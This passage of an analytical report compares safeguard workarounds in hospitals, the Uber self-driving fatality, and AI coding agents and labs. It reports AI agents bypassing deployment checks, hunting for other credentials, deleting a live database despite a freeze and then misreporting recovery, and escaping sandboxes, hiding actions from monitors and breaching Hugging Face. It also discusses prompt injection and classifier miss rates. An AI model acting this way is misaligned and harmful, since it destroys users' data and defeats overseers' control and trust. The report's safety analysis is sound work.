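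Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* that hospital work usually goes well because staff adjust what they do to the conditions they find, and that trying to stop these adjustments would make care worse. This is nearly the opposite of how this report has treated workarounds so far, which is mainly as a weakness in containment. They use "Safety-I" for the traditional approach, which looks for what went wrong and tries to prevent it, and "Safety-II" for the study of how everyday work succeeds.

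A central part of their argument is the difference between work as procedure writers imagine it and work as staff do it. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and the guideline for a complaint as common as asthma can run to fifty pages. An emergency doctor who followed all of these rules for every patient would have almost no time to treat anyone. The bar-code research partly supports their argument. Koppel and colleagues accepted that some workarounds may be harmless or beneficial, and that a nurse may deliberately skip a scan to give an urgent drug sooner.

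This is a strong objection to treating every departure from procedure as a fault, but Hollnagel and colleagues' conclusion that safety cannot be managed by constraining normal work is less convincing. Scanning is such a constraint, and nurses changed what they were doing after thousands of its warnings. A particular workaround may also be unsafe even when most work goes well, just as the shuttle's seals were unsound despite its safe landings. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) also objects that Safety-I bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the field, since Hollnagel and colleagues want to keep many existing methods and combine them with theirs.

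*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) examines what happens after staff successfully work around a problem. The researchers observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems such as missing supplies, broken equipment or incomplete information. For 93% of the problems, nurses did what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient and did nothing more about it. Only 7% of their responses drew anyone's attention to the underlying cause, even though the researchers counted a brief report as doing so.

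One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, including extra for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit may have run short, and the people who supplied linen never learned that they had sent too little. Nurses had understandable reasons for working this way. They were short of time and took satisfaction in coping, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to deal with such disruptions alone. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since most of the hospitals had been chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing.

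Tucker and Edmondson studied shortages and interruptions more than bypassed safeguards, and fetching missing linen does not remove a safety barrier. But their finding shows a problem that Safety-II can miss. An adjustment can be right for the current patient and still leave the fault in place for the next one, and the better staff are at coping, the less managers hear about what is wrong.

BCMA overrides partly avoid this problem because they leave a record. At the East Coast hospitals, nurses cited dead batteries, broken scanners or similar failures in hundreds of overrides in one month, and one hospital system replaced the batteries in all its machines. If the nurses had instead scanned spare barcodes on a working machine, the log would have shown nothing wrong.

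## Automated driving: the Uber test-car death and inattentive drivers

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car built by Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking down towards her phone. ATG had itself removed or weakened several of the test cars' safeguards, whereas the nurses who scanned spare barcodes were getting round a safeguard that other people had designed.

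The car was a Volvo XC90 to which ATG had added its own sensors and driving software. The software did all the driving on routes that ATG had mapped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using that object's earlier positions.

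| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
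| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, but the software erased the record of her movement each time it reclassified her, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. ATG had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although its operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing this.

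### The one-second delay

ATG had limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², about 70% of what the car's brakes could manage, and deceleration could not build up faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If it still could not prevent the collision after that second, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

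ATG told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable for immature software, since a car that stops suddenly for a shadow may get hit from behind. But ATG left the operator as the main protection in an emergency, and the software did not warn her when the delay began.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking immediately but kept to ATG's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at somewhere between 31 and 35 mph. Braking would have built up so slowly that it took more than a second to reach full strength. After the crash, ATG removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about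 22 or 23 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little. (These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes themselves.)

The evidence that production pressure led to these limits is circumstantial. In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former ATG employees and read internal emails. Managers were preparing a demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and some employees said they feared he would cancel the project. In November 2017, a product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

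In their email, the engineers justified this on safety grounds because they thought sudden manoeuvres could endanger other road users if the operator did not take over in time. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The company's wish for a smoother ride is therefore documented, but only the timing suggests that it influenced the braking decision. Some employees blamed poor communication between teams more than a deliberate trade-off.

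### Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking system switched off whenever ATG's software was driving, an arrangement Volvo had made possible. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Fortune (2018) had earlier reported, from the NTSB's preliminary findings, that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". That sounds more like the reason for ATG's own braking delay, and the final report did not give it as a reason for switching off Volvo's system.

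The technical problem was real, but ATG could have solved it before testing on public roads. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, ATG had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system took priority. Nobody has produced evidence that ATG left the problem unsolved because it was in a hurry, though commercial pressure makes that plausible. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018.

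Volvo simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be too favourable, because Volvo had an interest in them and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the system's 43 mph limit for pedestrians. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organization, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

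### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. ATG then put a tablet in the cars that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

The evidence of production pressure is much stronger for the move to one operator than for either braking decision. ATG told the NTSB that having one operator per car let it run more test cars. It also argued that the tablet made the second person unnecessary, but operators now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The second person could spot hazards, and might also have discouraged the first from watching television.

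The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react to Herzberg and stop in time. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause.

It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system because it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had little reason to expect trouble, whereas doctors stop reading alerts because so many are false. ATG filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine.

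Vasquez watched television for her own entertainment, which did not help Uber's output. But ATG measured progress by how far its cars drove without human help, so an operator who took control made the results look worse. This could have discouraged even attentive operators from intervening. According to Business Insider, the company later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives".

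### Responsibility for the crash

The NTSB found that ATG's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. ATG had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also served as its safety manager. Its policy required a drug test after a crash, but nobody tested Vasquez. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had impaired her, and concluded that drug use might have impaired Herzberg's judgement. It also criticized Arizona for not reviewing companies' safety plans before they tested on public roads.

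The NTSB did not mention schedules or commercial pressure in any of its 19 findings. Its chairman came closer when he described a company that "did not make safety the top priority", as quoted in Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). Production pressure can lead a company to give safety too little priority, but so can inexperience, and ATG had a lot of both.

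Managers had received at least one warning. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) described a leaked email in which the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations told executives, days before the crash, that the cars were "routinely in accidents". ATG's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. These figures support the complaint that accidents were frequent, but managers would not have learned from them that the software might fail to recognize a pedestrian.

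Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The company settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. An attentive operator would have had more than an instant, though the objection is a fair one to relying on human backup in general.

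The criminal case therefore dealt with the last safeguard to fail. Vasquez had not removed the second operator or switched off Volvo's braking, and the people who made those decisions did not face charges for them.

### Drivers who defeat attention checks

Some cars sold to the public also have systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. The NTSB had already cited inattention and too much trust in automation as causes of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

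Tesla's cars gave a warning when they did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel. Some owners evidently disliked the warnings, because a company unconnected with Tesla sold a "nag reduction device" to defeat the check. In June 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered the company to stop selling it. NHTSA said in its *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) that the product's primary function was to disable a safety feature. The agency gave the company until 29 June to certify that it had stopped marketing and distributing the device, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Autopilot ‘Nag Reduction Device’ Targeted by U.S. Agency* (2018).

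The order does not show how many drivers used such devices or whether anyone crashed as a result. Stopping one seller also does not remove drivers' reason for using the devices, much as a stronger interlock does not remove operators' reason for bypassing it when a machine is awkward to use with its guard shut.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added warnings and checks. In April 2024, the regulator opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate. It cited crashes involving updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it, which made that part dependent on the cooperation of the people whose behaviour it was supposed to change.

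A driver who buys a device to silence the warnings passes James's test more clearly than anyone at ATG. The driver wants to stop supervising the car, the warnings get in the way, and the driver finds a way around them. ATG's engineers controlled the test car's design, so they could simply switch off a safeguard. The driver also wants convenience and is under no production pressure, whereas ATG wanted to test more cars and, according to its employees, to give passengers a smoother ride.

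The driving software had no part in either decision. It could route around objects in the road, and 1.5 seconds before the crash it planned to steer around Herzberg, so it was goal-directed in dealing with some obstacles. But it did not search for a way around ATG's limits on its braking, even when those limits kept it from avoiding a collision.

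## Coding agents run without permission checks

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The user describes a task, the model produces a command, and ordinary software runs it. The result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or the user steps in. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

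So a coding agent is not goalless in the way a reactor is. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, gives examples from its incident log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When a check stopped one agent from deploying software, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent could not log in to a service and began searching the computer for other access keys. Both agents pass James's test. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeager attempts to finish the user's task, and says it does not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own. Only people got around the safeguards on Uber's test car, but a coding agent may get around safeguards too, and people decide how many it meets.

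### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt: the agent waits for the user to approve a command | Any harmful action that the user recognizes in time | An interruption for each command, and the time to read it |
| Sandbox: the agent works in an isolated part of the computer | Damage to anything outside | Configuring each new tool. Work that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation |
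| Restricted credentials: the agent's account lacks certain powers | Actions the account cannot perform, such as deleting live data | Setting up separate accounts, and doing the excluded work another way |

Permission prompts take no effort to set up but a lot to use properly. Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Reading 100 commands at half a minute each would take 50 minutes, while approving them unread at two seconds each would take just over three. Users can also turn the prompts off. Sandboxes and restricted credentials take more work to set up, but they limit what an agent can do even when nobody is paying attention.

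### How closely people read the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post gave 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, though they may do so because they dislike a plan rather than because it looks dangerous.

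In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks. At one point in each session, the tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without examining them because there are so many, would produce that fall. The fall could also occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue does not explain why about 83% approved the command early in the session. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing an automatic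 replacement for the prompts.

By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had already written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. Both bypasses are authorized, since the product offers them as settings. Anthropic reports that prompt fatigue was pushing engineers at one customer, Gusto, towards skipping the checks entirely.

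### Experienced users also interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

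That reading is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users supervise as closely as before. Someone who approves every command has little need to interrupt, so interruptions could rise when approvals stop even if the user pays less attention overall. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were evidently watching, but an interruption may come too late to stop a deletion. The comparison also covers only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

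Most of what agents do carries little risk. Anthropic used its model to classify nearly a million actions by customers' agents. The model classified 73% as having some human involvement and only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that took several hundred actions a day would do something irreversible a few times a day.

### A company that set out to double its output

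Developers usually submit changes to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it. This review is a second check on an agent's work, after the permission prompt. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changed at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

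| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, but the total had tripled. If the shares and totals cover the same months, the number of pull requests that a human commented on rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

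He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by "routing work around human review". Near the end of the period, it began approving some pull requests automatically. This fits the claim about production pressure fairly well, because the company had a public target and review was delaying the work that counted towards it. But output changed little when the target was announced and rose mainly as each developer used the tools more. The same shift might have happened without a target at any company where code suddenly became easy to write.

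The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious defects, at least one of these measures should have got worse. But a change is reversed only if someone notices the problem, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

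*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source repositories. Agents alone had reviewed most of the rest, so about 16% of all the agent-written pull requests had a recorded human review. Maintainers can read code without leaving a comment, so the share that humans reviewed is probably higher.

When people do review agents' code, they seem to check it before approving it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from humans, although agents' pull requests were merged faster on average. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written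 changes took about 20% longer to merge after human review began than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The findings on merge time may differ because people give agents simpler work in open-source projects.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. He had spent nine days on an app for a database of business contacts, according to a news article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He told the agent to freeze the code, but it then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

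According to Gizmodo, the agent had run the command after finding what looked like an empty database. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did so with a rollback function that Replit's documentation already described. Much of the coverage repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". The model generated that statement in response to Lemkin's questions, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, especially as the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

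The agent could delete the live data because Replit had given it access. A company post quoted by PulseAugur acknowledged that, until the incident, Replit's apps used one database for both development and live customer data. An agent that needed to change the database to do its job could therefore also destroy customer records. Sharing the database had made changes simpler, according to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. The motive was convenience, and there is no sign that a deadline was involved.

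The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no technical control kept the agent from changing the live data. The case therefore resembles the Therac-25's missing interlocks more than a bypassed machine guard. An account without permission to delete live records would very probably have prevented the loss. SaaStr concluded that critical systems need controls that block unauthorized changes, no matter who or what makes them.

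Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. When the agent needs to look at live data, Replit now gives it a read-only copy.

In a forum thread called *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user accepted the reasons for separating the production and development databases but found it "a little annoying" during rapid development, and asked how to go back. Others suggested ways to do so. One thread is not enough to tell how common this was, but the people in it were looking for a way around a working barrier so they could build faster.

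### The argument from the absence of attacks

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay applying Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance to AI products. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger as arguing that companies treat a model's output as reliable and let it trigger actions with real consequences, although the model may not follow instructions consistently, particularly under attack. Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors and users relax their guard or drop human oversight, and they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

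This is the shuttle managers' argument from 24 safe flights, and it is even weaker when the danger comes from an attacker. Cold weather was no more likely on the day of an important launch, but attackers have more reason to try as people give agents access to more money and data. Years without a serious attack on less powerful agents are therefore weak evidence about the risk to current ones.

Willison had been worrying about the same thing, and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm. He has predicted a "Challenger disaster" for AI three years in a row, according to *AI state of the union*, a summary of an interview he gave in April 2026. The disaster had not happened by then, which counts somewhat against his prediction. But under his theory, each safe year also makes people more careless, so it is hard to say how many quiet years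 would prove him wrong.

Rehberger's description is less fair to vendors that test their products against attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with the new automatic checks. If the attempts were independent, the calculation used for the shuttle's 24 safe flights puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not really independent, and counting each scenario once raises the bound to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks to an older Claude model, and attacks tuned to the current ones might succeed more often.

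The criticism seems to fit users more closely. Anthropic interprets their growing willingness to let Claude Code run without approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". Some of that trust is probably justified, because users learn over hundreds of sessions which ordinary mistakes an agent makes. They learn much less about prompt injection, which most of them may never have encountered.

### Designs with fewer prompts

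In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its replacement for the permission prompts, the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans. Actions such as reading files or editing code inside the project go ahead without a check. A second model, the classifier, examines the remaining actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorized. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence it. Auto mode ignores users' existing rules if they are broad enough to let any command skip the classifier.

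A blocked agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. Because the agent may keep trying, the user has to decide after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, but auto mode blocked it.

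In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, so it should interrupt users far less than prompts do. But it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real use. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode might be worse than prompts for someone who reads every command carefully.

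The later experiment suggests that few people do. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so the two checks together would have blocked 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The company also reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. That may partly reflect who adopts auto mode, but people have less reason to switch off a safeguard that speeds up their work.

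Automatic checks are weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, its classifier still missed 7% of the examples. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. In the April interview, Willison called detection rates of 85% to 97% a failing grade.

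He would rather limit what the agent can do. He says an agent can leak private data if it has access to the data, reads material that an attacker might have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, even if the attacker fools the agent. But an agent that can't send anything out also can't answer its user's email, which gives the user a reason to restore that ability.

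## AI developers under release pressure, 2025–2026

Developers who turn off Claude Code's permission prompts mostly put their own work at risk. The companies that train the models decide which safeguards exist, and they compete to release better models. Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that these companies are drifting towards failure much as NASA did before Challenger. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

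### Four conditions found before earlier disasters

Barkett and colleagues name four conditions that the Challenger disaster shared with the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They think all four are now present at AI developers.

AI developers face production pressure from competition among a handful of companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Past success gives false assurance, as the shuttle's 24 safe flights did. Each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one, even if the next one is much more capable. Because of structural secrecy, a safety researcher's warning may never reach the people who decide on a release. Independent oversight is also weakened, as it was at Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety analysis that the American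 aviation regulator was supposed to supervise. AI developers similarly write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results.

All three comparison cases ended in disaster, so Perrow's complaint about inquiries that ignore plants without accidents also applies here. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends badly. They also concede that AI developers know far more about their own risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

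Competition may also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy a rival's safety practice once that practice starts to attract recruits away from them. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so this is a flattering account of his own company's strategy. He also calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

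### Learning or normalization?

Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence does not settle whether AI companies are normalizing deviance or learning under difficult conditions. Safety researchers have resigned in public and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could happen in either case. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test based on whether a company changes its policies in response to new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or in response to what competitors do, which would suggest normalization of deviance.

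Normalization would also change the wording of the policies, making procedures more permissive and entrenching any provisions for adjusting to competitors, while learning would refine or strengthen the capability thresholds at which stricter safeguards apply. Barkett and colleagues leave checking the policies to later researchers.

An event can be both a competitor's move and relevant to safety. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, holding back a similar model then protects the public less.

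### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and weakened that promise. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported.

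Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that paused alone would fall behind without removing the danger. Anthropic also said that the policy environment had "shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

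Judged by the test, this looks like normalization, because the company relaxed a commitment and cited competition as a reason. The wording fits as well. Version 3.0 has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had it in version 3.4 that July. (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July, after four in the previous two and a half years, but the number of revisions says nothing about their direction.)

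The new policy also adds some requirements. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and seek outside review of those reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited the company with announcing the change openly, and said the old policy had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. But he argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. He called the new version a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

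One of the roadmap's goals was to automate the search for weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and to do so at least as well as the outside participants in the company's bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early. This is some evidence that nonbinding goals can still produce work, although Anthropic both set the goal and assessed the result.

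"Normalization of deviance" may be the wrong name for the February change. NASA's managers came to see damaged seals as acceptable because the shuttle kept returning safely. Anthropic instead made a deliberate trade-off under competitive pressure, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good, not that pauses had proved unnecessary. Barkett and colleagues' test cannot distinguish the two cases because it is based on what preceded a change, not on how people justified it.

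### The pauses of August to November

OpenAI's decisions later in the year look more like learning. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports the company's estimate that this adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

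OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access.

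During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them reach the internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. OpenAI fixed these problems before restarting. In October, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that neither organization had verified this.

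All three decisions followed new information about safety, and each delayed OpenAI while its competitors kept working. But they also followed a very public embarrassment, and a company worried only about its reputation might have done much the same. NASA also grounded the shuttle after the Challenger disaster, but it still lost a second one, Columbia, in 2003.

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is harder to classify. The company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* explained that Anthropic had also held back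 some new models because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough. Neither decision followed a competitor's release.

The delay lasted only six weeks, but METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had gone public 11 days before the announcement, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day price move can have many causes, but there was no sign that investors reacted badly to the delay.

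Amodei also called for a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would resemble the promise that Anthropic had weakened in February, but it would bind every developer. The request fits the company's argument that the problem with pausing was having to do it alone, and it suggests that Anthropic had not simply got used to the risk.

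### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's response to the earlier warnings is probably better evidence than its response to the accident, because almost any organization will stop after an accident. The agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. During training runs in May, other agents had begun leaving messages for one another on that server, and some had used it to reach the internet.

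| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
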